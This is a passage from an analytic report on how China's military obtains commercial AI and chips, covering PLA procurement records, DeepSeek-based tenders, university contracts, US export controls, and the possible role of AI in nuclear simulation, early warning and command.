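*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that came before the awards, from the same two years, and concentrates on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to combine data from different sensors, advise commanders, find ships and submarines, track satellites, and make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the requests seem intended to offset American advantages at sea and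 in space.

Most of these projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. The requests are surprisingly frank about sensitive subjects such as targeting satellites, probably because the PLA wants to reach companies it doesn't already know.

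Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a reliable success rate. The requests include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so a single purchase can appear more than once, and the PLA may not publish every award. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the resulting products worked or whether any unit adopted them. The study is also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually.

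Neither CSET dataset contains classified documents. Contracts for nuclear weapons or their command systems would almost certainly be classified, so they would be missing from the data whether or not the nuclear force uses commercial AI.

The CSET study identifies the Rocket Force as a customer of Sichuan Tengden, a private company that sold it the TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone. The Rocket Force has used the drone for reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon. But Tengden is not purely a product of the civilian economy, since its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute and two provincial-level governments invested in it. There is no sign that the drone has a nuclear mission.

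### Subcontracts under the state arms makers

The PLA buys most of its large systems from state-owned conglomerates, which need components and software from other companies. A private company can therefore supply the military without signing a contract with it. The conglomerates issued a minority of the notices in CSET's award data, so some of these deals are visible, but most probably are not.

In February 2025 Norinco, the state-owned maker of army weapons, unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. According to Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records, the vehicle runs on a model from the AI company DeepSeek. Landship Information Technology, another Chinese company, fits AI systems into Norinco's military vehicles. In a white paper marketing its services, Landship says its technology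 can quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft.

The same company can use more than one channel to reach the military. PIESAT, a satellite and software company listed in Shanghai, has partnerships with CETC and with both of China's state-owned aerospace conglomerates. It also sells directly to the PLA, which paid it $572,622 for a data-analysis and AI system.

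Subcontracting makes the split between state and private suppliers less certain. State-owned enterprises probably passed some of their 63% on to private companies, while some of the 26% that went to nontraditional vendors may have gone to companies with hidden state owners. Nobody outside China can say which effect is larger.

If commercial AI reaches China's nuclear missiles, subcontracting is probably the most likely route. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a major missile producer, has bought AI hardware from a private company, Shanxi 100 Trust. But CASC also makes drones and runs a satellite launch centre, and there is no public evidence of which part of its business the hardware serves.

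### University laboratories

Universities supply the PLA with working software as well as basic research. The repeat contract winners in CSET's data include 51 universities, most of them civilian. The Seven Sons of National Defence together won 114 contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones.

Some of the others are less obvious military suppliers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their defence links, considers East China Normal University low-risk. The university won five AI-related contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which the institute does not rate, won a contract for a prototype that would help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

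Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a leading civilian centre of AI research, is an example of how close published research can be to military contracts. In January 2024 its researchers published a study of how AI could run "kill webs" in naval combat. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, often with a fixed set of sensors and weapons. In a kill web, many sensors can pass targets to many weapons, so the force can reroute an attack if some are lost. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, a Wall Street Journal article (Chin, 2025), reports that the study showed how software could do this rerouting in real time as a battle changed. Six days after publication of the study, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice.

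The PLA's purchase was almost certainly under way before the study appeared, because six days is too short to write a tender, collect bids and choose a winner. The study and the purchase probably came from the same line of work. If so, the journal article made public part of a project that the military already wanted.

The kill-web contract was the university's seventh public AI contract with the military since the start of 2023. Chin counts seven more before the end of 2024, while CSET counts 15 in all. The other projects included tracking fast-moving targets, quickly generating designs for underwater drones, and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies. The university also has research agreements with state-owned aircraft makers and shipbuilders, and its president praised its work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech. The kill-web contract does not show that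 the software works or that the navy uses it.

Military academies publish a great deal of similar research. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Many cover specific steps in the kill chain, such as recognising targets, planning missile trajectories or dividing targets among drones. Nearly all of these uses are at the research stage, and Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what military units do. In January 2026, however, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200.

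The PLA also writes about logistics, where it could borrow more directly from business. Its army, navy and air force have all reported using AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to also adopt inventory software and self-driving technology from Chinese industry. This is reasonable, but it is an inference.

### Open-weight models

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, makes open-weight models, so a contractor can run one on a closed military network and connect it to a unit's own data. The PLA does not have to send secrets to an outside company, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. Chinese writers call this independence "algorithmic sovereignty".

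The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

These numbers are small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and later accounts have inflated them. Sun writes that Jamestown examined hundreds of DeepSeek-specific tenders. But according to Reuters, Jamestown's researcher analysed several hundred PLA tenders, and Jamestown itself refers to only dozens that called for DeepSeek.

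A contractor that supplies AI to the military may be selling mostly computers. 100 Trust, the company that supplied CASC, won one of the largest contracts in Jamestown's study. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of renminbi, or at least a few million dollars, and are all for AI hardware, which it builds mainly around chips from the Chinese company Huawei. When the model is free, contractors earn money by installing it on approved machines and making it useful.

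It is unclear whether DeepSeek itself helps the military. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The tenders cannot show whether DeepSeek was involved, because a contractor can adapt an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

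The US and Chinese militaries both now depend on commercial AI. Developers of open-weight models have no practical way to refuse military use. Developers that keep control of their models can try to set conditions, but this does not always work. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared the American company Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to remove safeguards against uses such as autonomous weapons. Asia Times, citing the writer Michael Gregory, reports that the US military still kept using Anthropic's Claude to target bombing sites in Iran.

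Chinese researchers make impressive claims about what the PLA could do with DeepSeek. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task it said would have taken a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also strange, since 48 hours for 10,000 scenarios is about 17 seconds each. No staff does serious planning at that speed, so the scenarios must have been very simple or the human benchmark was not meaningful.

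Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claim that DeepSeek's design cuts training energy by about 40% compared with systems in the class of GPT-4, an American model from 2023. Another Chinese paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth of GPT-4's size, but that comparison is based on a guess because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

The reported uses are more modest. A senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute in Shenyang said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Beihang University applied for a patent on using it to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Police are also adopting DeepSeek, mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The Jamestown Foundation itself describes adoption as at an early stage.

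### Commercial data and imagery

AI that recognises ships or launchers needs many examples to learn from and a steady supply of new images to search. The PLA has its own satellites, but commercial companies can supplement their imagery. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would combine images from military, civilian and foreign-owned satellites. Other requests involved news reports, social media, location data from commercial vendors, and the public signals that most ships broadcast to avoid collisions.

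Some of this data is public, but the PLA would have to buy the rest. A mapping company or satellite operator that sells to farmers and insurers can sell the same product to the military. These sales are very hard to monitor because neither the product nor the contract has to look military. The data also goes out of date, so to follow moving ships or trucks the PLA would need an ongoing subscription, which a foreign supplier could cancel.

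The requests show that the PLA wants such data, but they don't show that any particular company has sold it. There is slightly more evidence of work on the software. In June 2025 the Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in overhead images. The filing is evidence of research, but as Reuters notes of all the patents it reviewed, a filing does not necessarily mean that anyone has a working system. Target detection is also just as useful for conventional missile strikes, a large part of the Rocket Force's job, as for nuclear ones.

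### Obstacles inside China

The secrecy rules that burden private defence suppliers also apply to AI. 100 Trust is eligible for classified projects, so it can compete with state-owned companies, but a small software firm may find eligibility slow and expensive to obtain. Many of the requests in the *Wish List* study also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes new companies, often the most inventive in the field.

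Some problems would remain even if procurement worked perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors complain of scarce data and inadequate algorithms. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few records of real combat for training models. Exercises and simulations can fill part of the gap, but a model trained on them may learn the habits of the people who designed them. The shortage is worse for nuclear war, because there has never been a nuclear exchange.

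The PLA's writings on logistics show the data problem more clearly than its talk of "instant kills" does. Researchers at the logistics force's engineering university want AI to adjust deliveries during battle and humanoid robots to carry supplies. They concede that this is not yet possible, partly because the algorithms are not reliable enough.

Some PLA analysts quoted by Jamestown also fear that relying on "black-box" systems, whose reasoning they cannot inspect, would weaken human oversight and make it unclear who was responsible for a lethal mistake. Researchers at the army's artillery and air-defence academy think that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small unmanned vehicles, and that its V3 model reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Their comparison is shaky, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size. Evaluators at defence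 institutes have criticised the models' unstable response times and said that tests of the models were too small to support firm conclusions. Others point out that publicly available code gives an enemy more chances to find weaknesses.

The PLA has started to fund work on some of these concerns, including a contract for Beijing Jiaotong University to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. But PLA writers warn that many of the commanders who would have to judge such systems don't understand AI well. They also warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander receives only what the software has selected. The PLA wants AI partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, but the officers who most need the help may be the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.

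These debates probably slow adoption in some places, but they have not stopped the PLA from ordering more AI. CSET found Chinese defence experts describing obstacles to military AI in 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, before the rise in contracts recorded in its later study.

Corruption is harder to measure. On 8 February 2026 the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified materials in a bid, and banned it from all military procurement for a year. According to Sun, falsified bids are fairly common, but this 266-person company was eligible for classified work and said Xi had reviewed its products three times. If a supplier with those credentials was cheating, contract counts are a poor measure of what the PLA has received. The ban also shows that the PLA sometimes catches and punishes offenders.

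Purges of the officer corps have also disrupted procurement on the military's side. Sun cites a database that lists more than 100 generals and lieutenant generals whom the leadership has removed, many over procurement corruption in the Rocket Force and the equipment development system. He argues that the purges have helped private AI companies by breaking up the relationships through which state-owned companies won contracts, which gave an advantage to firms that compete on speed.

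That may be true of small software contracts, but Sun offers little direct evidence beyond the record of 100 Trust, and state-owned enterprises still received most of the disclosed money in 2023 and 2024. It is even less likely to be true of the Rocket Force's most sensitive systems, because officials who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs over procurement have good reason to avoid an unfamiliar supplier, even one that delivers quickly.

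## Chips, weapons laboratories and US export controls

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), the state institute that designs China's nuclear warheads, has been obtaining commercial chips for years, although the United States put it on an export blacklist in 1997. For the Wall Street Journal's *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (2023), Liza Lin and Dan Strumpf reviewed procurement documents and found that CAEP had bought chips from American makers, including Intel and Nvidia, at least a dozen times in two and a half years.

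The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) bought US chips from resellers in China, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. The Wall Street Journal also found at least 34 CAEP research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American semiconductors. Nuclear experts linked at least seven of the papers to maintaining the nuclear stockpile.

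CAEP's purchases of Intel processors are among the best-documented links between commercial technology and China's nuclear weapons. But they do not show that CAEP was using AI, because Intel processors run all kinds of scientific software. They also do not show that military-civil fusion played a part, since a laboratory can buy from a reseller without any policy to encourage it.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) provides newer but less specific evidence. The corporate-data company analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found the Rocket Force among the buyers of advanced computing. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), units that simulate nuclear explosions also sought Nvidia's chips. Suppliers agreed to deliver in some cases,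 but the records do not document the final deliveries.

### Simulation in place of testing

China last announced a nuclear test in 1996, and the United States last tested in 1992. Warheads change as their plutonium, explosives and plastics deteriorate, and replacement parts are never quite identical to the originals. Engineers used to settle doubts about a design by exploding a warhead, but now they rely on simulation. A program divides the warhead into many small cells and calculates, in tiny time steps, how the pressure, heat and nuclear reactions in each cell affect its neighbours. Scientists check the results against data from old tests and from laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

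China conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so CAEP has much less data for checking its simulation programs. This gives China a stronger reason to invest in simulation, but also a reason to trust the results less.

AI can make simulation faster. Scientists run the full simulation many times, then train a neural network to predict its output. The network gives approximate answers almost immediately, so designers can try thousands of variations and run the full simulation only on the most promising ones. However, the network can be badly wrong about designs unlike those it was trained on, and without testing, an error may go unnoticed. AI can also compare scans of ageing parts to find defects.

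The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, published an AI strategy in March 2024 that covers faster design and modelling, manufacturing, certification, and monitoring of the stockpile (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI). In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement under which the national laboratories could give as many as 15,000 researchers access to its models, and the company would help install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The stated purpose of the agreement's nuclear work is "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials", so the agreement is not evidence that OpenAI's models help design warheads. A presidential order of November 2025 added the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to fields such as advanced manufacturing and nuclear fusion.

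CAEP's published AI research is more scattered. Saalman lists work on generative AI, neural networks for three-dimensional imaging of particles, chemical materials, and deep learning to simulate debris from very fast collisions. CAEP's graduate school held a seminar on AI in materials science in Chengdu in 2023, and CAEP collaborates with universities such as Tsinghua. All these subjects could help a weapons designer, but most also have obvious civilian uses. Simulating debris, for example, helps engineers protect satellites.

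Most of what Chinese institutions publish about AI and nuclear technology concerns power stations. In 2025, for example, the state nuclear company's power business connected DeepSeek to its AI platform, but this is not evidence of AI use in warheads. On the scale used in this report, CAEP's AI work therefore counts as researched use, and its use in warheads is inferred. The US laboratories' adoption of AI is documented, at least in outline. Saalman finds that the United States publishes far more than China about AI and nuclear weapons, but this difference in openness may not reflect a difference in use.

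### How Washington turned fusion into law

CAEP is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send listed organisations American technology covered by the rules. The National University of Defense Technology has been on the list since 2015, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which develops supercomputers for the PLA, since 2019. Separate military end-user rules restrict exports of certain goods to armed forces and their suppliers in China and some other countries, even if they are not on the Entity List.

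Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until 2030. A company can qualify if it is owned by or affiliated with certain Chinese state bodies, or if it is what the law calls a "military-civil fusion contributor". According to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026), a company may count as a contributor because it is affiliated with the PLA, the state agency for the defence industry, or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

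The Pentagon announced its current list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. The list includes several of China's best-known AI companies, and the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the legal grounds for each in a sentence or two.

| Company | Main grounds for listing | Named as a fusion contributor? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Affiliation with the industry ministry and the commission that manages state assets | Yes |
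| Baidu | The same | Yes |
| SenseTime | The same | Yes |
| CloudWalk | Indirect state ownership; government "Little Giant" award | Yes |
| Huawei | Affiliation with the industry ministry and the state-assets commission | No |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | No |
| Yitu | Indirect state ownership; affiliation with the PLA and other state bodies | No |

The "contributor" label is an unreliable guide to who takes part in fusion. Alibaba and Huawei have the same kinds of affiliation, but the notice calls only Alibaba a contributor. The industry ministry deals with technology companies of every kind, so "affiliation" with it does not show that a company has passed technology to the PLA. Robot makers and solar-panel manufacturers are in the category because they received "Little Giant" status, an award for promising specialised firms. Geosun is listed as a contributor because it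 holds a military production licence, which is much closer to what Chinese officials mean by fusion.

The list also omits companies with better-documented military sales, including DeepSeek, Landship, 100 Trust and Sichuan Tengden, the private company that sold the Rocket Force its drones. This is partly because the law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. That limit makes sense for a law meant to protect American buyers and investors, but it means the list cannot serve as a directory of PLA suppliers.

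Since the end of June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with the 188 listed companies, and from July 2027 it will not buy from suppliers that use their components, according to The Wire China. A listing does not ban exports, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that listed companies face a higher risk of falling under the military end-user rules and of restrictions on American investors.

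Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless", according to Space War. The Chinese Embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* reported. The companies have a point, because the Pentagon's published grounds are thin, though it may have secret evidence. Baidu did set up a joint laboratory with a state defence conglomerate, but the notice does not mention it.

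### The rules on chips

The chip rules apply to China as a whole, not only to blacklisted buyers. Since autumn 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips there, and for three years officials refused applications by default. The Trump administration then loosened the policy. In December 2025 the president approved sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best chip, in return for a share of the revenue.

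A January 2026 rule put this into effect by moving the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to case-by-case review, with a 25% tariff and a cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. An independent American laboratory must first test the chips in the United States, and exporters must identify intended remote users in China and several other countries. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* notes that officials still presume denial in many other cases.

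The Commerce Department has since tried to close a gap in the controls. Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying chips outside China, and it was unclear whether they needed a licence. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the department confirmed that they need one wherever they are located (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

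Chinese companies could also rent time on Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's November note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

That same week, Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping to China the older data-centre chips it had permission to sell there, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, says the US could make deals with Beijing or enforce the controls robustly, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

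### What the PLA has been seeking

More than 540 of WireScreen's records name a specific AI chip. The A100 is the most common, with 177 records, followed by the A800, with 70. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year. The more powerful H100 appears in 58 records.

The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters, in an earlier investigation of PLA use of Nvidia chips, could not tell whether the military had stockpiled them before the export controls. Stockpiling is plausible for the A100, which had been on sale since 2020, but much less plausible for the H100, because Nvidia had barely started shipping it when Washington banned its export to China.

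The largest contract in WireScreen's study was worth about $55 million, more than 200 times the average AI contract in CSET's data. The National University of Defense Technology awarded it to Digital China, a publicly traded computer distributor, for a cluster of 474 connected machines.

Many of the other deals were harder to recognise. Military units asked for approved Chinese-brand servers with Nvidia chips inside, so that the purchase looked domestic. Some suppliers were shell companies with one employee, and some had switched from trading food to selling chips. The PLA's logistics force agreed to rent about $2.8 million of computing time from a commercial provider, Paratera. In such an arrangement, the chips stay in a civilian data centre in China and the military sends its work there. The November rule would not stop this because it targets data centres abroad.

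John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told the New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. His claim is too strong because the records don't show whether the technology was delivered, but it would be surprising if hundreds of requests over six years had produced nothing.

Purchases have continued since the study's records ended. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A blacklisted university with deep PLA ties bought H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). CNN found that at least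 six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted chips in recent years, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on 18 November, concluded that the PLA is seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese chips still trail them. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it. According to Newtalk, the report cites procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for uses that included nuclear simulation. WireScreen's study covers the same years and similar uses, so the two may draw on some of the same records.

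### Testing the case for controls

Chip controls have several purposes, including protecting America's commercial lead in AI. As a way to limit China's nuclear forces, they depend on four claims:

1. The PLA wants American chips and would struggle to replace them.
2. Better chips would make China's nuclear forces more capable.
3. Controls reduce the computing power that the PLA can use.
4. The benefits outweigh the reactions that controls provoke in China.

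The PLA clearly wants the chips, but it might manage without them. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He also said advanced AI systems typically need 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in the PLA's requests.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. The comparison is also misleading, because many military tasks need very few chips. One cyber unit wanted only four Nvidia servers that could run password-cracking software. But Rizzo is probably right that the PLA has alternatives. Huawei's 950PR performs between Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The PLA may prefer Nvidia's chips without depending on them, either because their software is better established or because the PLA's programs already run on them.

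The claim that better chips would strengthen the nuclear force is the weakest of the four. The basic designs of the warheads in today's US stockpile predate the end of American nuclear testing in 1992. When the US laboratories began to replace tests with simulation, their leading computer was ASCI Red, completed in 1997 and the first to exceed a trillion calculations per second. A single A100 chip has a peak speed of almost ten trillion calculations per second at the same precision. Laboratories now use far larger machines for warhead simulation, but China has large supercomputers too, and reportedly built some of the world's fastest with its own processors.

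The newest AI chips are not necessarily the best for simulating nuclear weapons. These simulations generally need very precise arithmetic, whereas AI training tolerates rough approximations, and chip makers have increasingly designed for AI training. The China Academy of Engineering Physics would still benefit from faster machines, especially if it wanted to train networks on large numbers of simulations. However, relying on chips two or three years behind Nvidia's best seems unlikely to prevent China from maintaining or building warheads.

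Other nuclear uses of AI would probably need even less computing power. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail, or looks for launchers in satellite images, can run on a few older chips. A language model for a command post needs more, but mostly for training, which a civilian company may already have done. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that DeepSeek trained a leading model on Nvidia chips. Contractors can then install that model for the PLA on Huawei hardware. The American chips that help the PLA most may therefore be in commercial data centres rather than military ones.

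US export controls seem to have had a large effect at the national level. According to Newtalk, the commission called China's shortage of computing power considerable and attributed it mainly to the controls. Costello also found failed tenders and shortages among military buyers, although he thinks the PLA took only about a year to adapt.

Export controls are much worse at keeping a few dozen chips from a determined buyer than at keeping out tens of thousands. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and would fit into seven typical AI servers. CAEP was still buying American chips more than 20 years after the United States blacklisted it, so it can probably obtain a few dozen more. A company that needs tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model has a much harder time hiding them. Controls can therefore slow the commercial AI that the PLA later borrows,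 but they are unlikely to stop a weapons laboratory from running its simulations. The remote-access rule is also unlikely to stop them, because CAEP is very unlikely to send warhead designs to a rented computer in Malaysia.

Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). A Fortune commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews puts the value of such chips held by Chinese companies and the military at $10 billion. Neither figure shows how many of the chips went to the PLA, let alone to its nuclear forces.

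US export controls directed against military-civil fusion may have the side effect of drawing private companies further into defence work. WireScreen identified 374 firms in the market that supplies the PLA with restricted computing. Some are long-established private or listed companies, and the controls gave the PLA more reason to use them as intermediaries, which has created military business for civilian firms.

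Resellers contribute little technology of their own, so the growth of a domestic chip industry matters more. The Jamestown Foundation found that Huawei chips were a selling point for companies that won PLA contracts. US export controls have probably accelerated this shift to domestic chips without being its main cause. Chinese regulations already encouraged the military to buy domestic products, and Beijing would want to reduce its dependence on a rival's chips even without the controls.

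US export controls could also affect China's sense of its own security. According to a Pentagon account quoted by the Heritage Foundation, Beijing condemned US competitive actions, including export controls, as intended to suppress China's economic and technological development. That complaint is about development and is not evidence that Chinese leaders see chip controls as an attempt to weaken their nuclear deterrent, but they could easily come to see them that way. American politicians often justify the controls on military grounds, Washington blacklisted CAEP because of its nuclear work, and Chinese strategists already worry that American AI could help find their missiles.

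Chip controls have at least complicated diplomacy. When the two governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss how to manage competition responsibly, while the Chinese side wanted technology restrictions eased, according to Saalman. The meeting produced no joint statement. Six months later the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the dispute over chips did not prevent all agreement.

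Export controls that weakened CAEP's simulations could make it harder for the United States to limit China's arsenal and nuclear testing. If Chinese planners expected 80% of their warheads to work instead of 95%, they would need about 19% more warheads to threaten the same retaliation. They could also resume nuclear testing to restore their confidence. There is no public sign that chip controls have weakened the simulations, and China's access to other computers makes this unlikely.

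## AI in early warning and nuclear command

Officers who think they see an incoming attack have only minutes to assess it, whereas warhead designers can rerun a simulation they doubt. Any AI that helps those officers could therefore affect whether China uses nuclear weapons. Public evidence on the subject is limited. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both Beijing and Washington as opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command. Analysts have to infer AI's role in China's system from what they know of its command structure and new warning sensors, and from papers and contracts that are mostly about other things.

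### From sensor to launch crew

The most detailed public reconstruction of China's early-warning and nuclear command chain is a 2024 study by Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. As Saalman summarises it, the chain begins with satellites and several kinds of radar, including some designed to detect stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. Joint command posts in the PLA's regional theatres collect and analyse the data. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, holds the authority to use nuclear weapons and sends its orders from the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. The theatre and service command posts are underground, on trucks or in aircraft, which gives some of them a chance of surviving an attack.

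A nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional campaigns. This saves time and presumably keeps regional commanders out of the decision, which would suit a leadership that has removed more than 100 senior officers.

If this reconstruction is right, warnings pass up through the theatre command posts, although orders bypass the joint command on the way down. Software that a theatre buys for conventional war could therefore affect a nuclear warning without anyone having planned it. Outsiders do not know whether China keeps conventional and nuclear data separate.

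### The new warning system

For most of its nuclear history, China had almost no early warning capability. Under its doctrine, a force that could survive a first strike did not need warning of one.

China now has much of the equipment for early warning. Warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines soon after launch. Radars detect the missile later, once it rises above their horizon, and can plot its course more precisely. Cheng lists three Chinese satellites that analysts believe are used to detect launches, and large radars at sites from Xinjiang in the west to Heilongjiang in the north-east. Beijing says the satellites are for telecommunications, but analysts doubt this, partly because it has published little about them. The Pentagon compares the radars to PAVE PAWS, an American early-warning radar. The PLA's Strategic Support Force ran them until Beijing dissolved the force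 in 2024, and Cheng thinks the Central Military Commission probably now oversees the warning system more closely.

David Logan and Phillip Saunders judge in a 2025 paper from the US National Defense University that China has met, or nearly met, the technical requirements for launch on warning. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2024 that China was bringing its newer silos into this posture. It is unclear how many of them will be on high alert.

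Chinese texts are harder to interpret. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* said that China could "rapidly launch a nuclear missile counterattack" before enemy warheads landed, provided it had confirmed that nuclear missiles were on their way. The 2020 edition dropped the passage and stressed high alert and fast response instead. Cheng infers that Beijing wants to be ready to fire before impact without committing to do so. That is plausible, but the omission has other possible explanations, including that the subject had become too sensitive to print.

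Engineers at the Rocket Force's university published at least three papers on early-warning counterstrike between 2017 and 2020. One covered how to measure the quality of warning information, and another used the Pentagon's framework for describing military systems. The engineers wanted to escape the "passive situation" of being able to hit back only after a nuclear strike. So part of the Rocket Force was studying this posture before outsiders discovered the silo fields in 2021.

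In its November 2025 white paper, China says it is building capabilities in "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) identifies the same four priorities in the 2015 defence white paper, so the 2025 wording does not necessarily announce a move to launch on warning, though it could be read as one. Beijing's stated aim has barely changed in ten years, despite major changes in its equipment.

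In September 2024 China fired a missile, probably a DF-31AG, into the Pacific, its first test in 44 years to land outside its territory. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, suggested that the PLA may have been simulating an early-warning counterstrike. A single test that the crew presumably knew about in advance is weak evidence of how the force would respond to a surprise attack.

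The danger of the posture depends heavily on two choices that China has not explained: whether officers could fire without asking Beijing, and how much confirmation of an attack it requires. Cheng thinks Xi would be reluctant to let officers fire without asking, given how far he has centralised power and how little he seems to trust the PLA. On confirmation, the United States looks for "dual phenomenology", meaning detection by two different kinds of sensor, and its president can still choose to wait for the first detonation.

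### AI from detection to launch

A nuclear decision has six stages at which AI might play a part: sensing, assessment, the planning of options, authorisation, transmission and launch.

Sensing is the most natural use. A satellite must distinguish a missile's exhaust from a fire or sunlight on cloud, and a radar must distinguish warheads from decoys. Neural networks are good at this kind of pattern recognition. In 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began researching their use to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. The PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly researched AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight and so cannot be tracked by extrapolating a simple arc.

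China's commercial satellites have produced more concrete results, though for a different task. In 2022 the AI on a Jilin-1 observation satellite reportedly identified small objects with 95% precision. An error rate of one in twenty is tolerable when counting ships but too high when deciding whether to retaliate.

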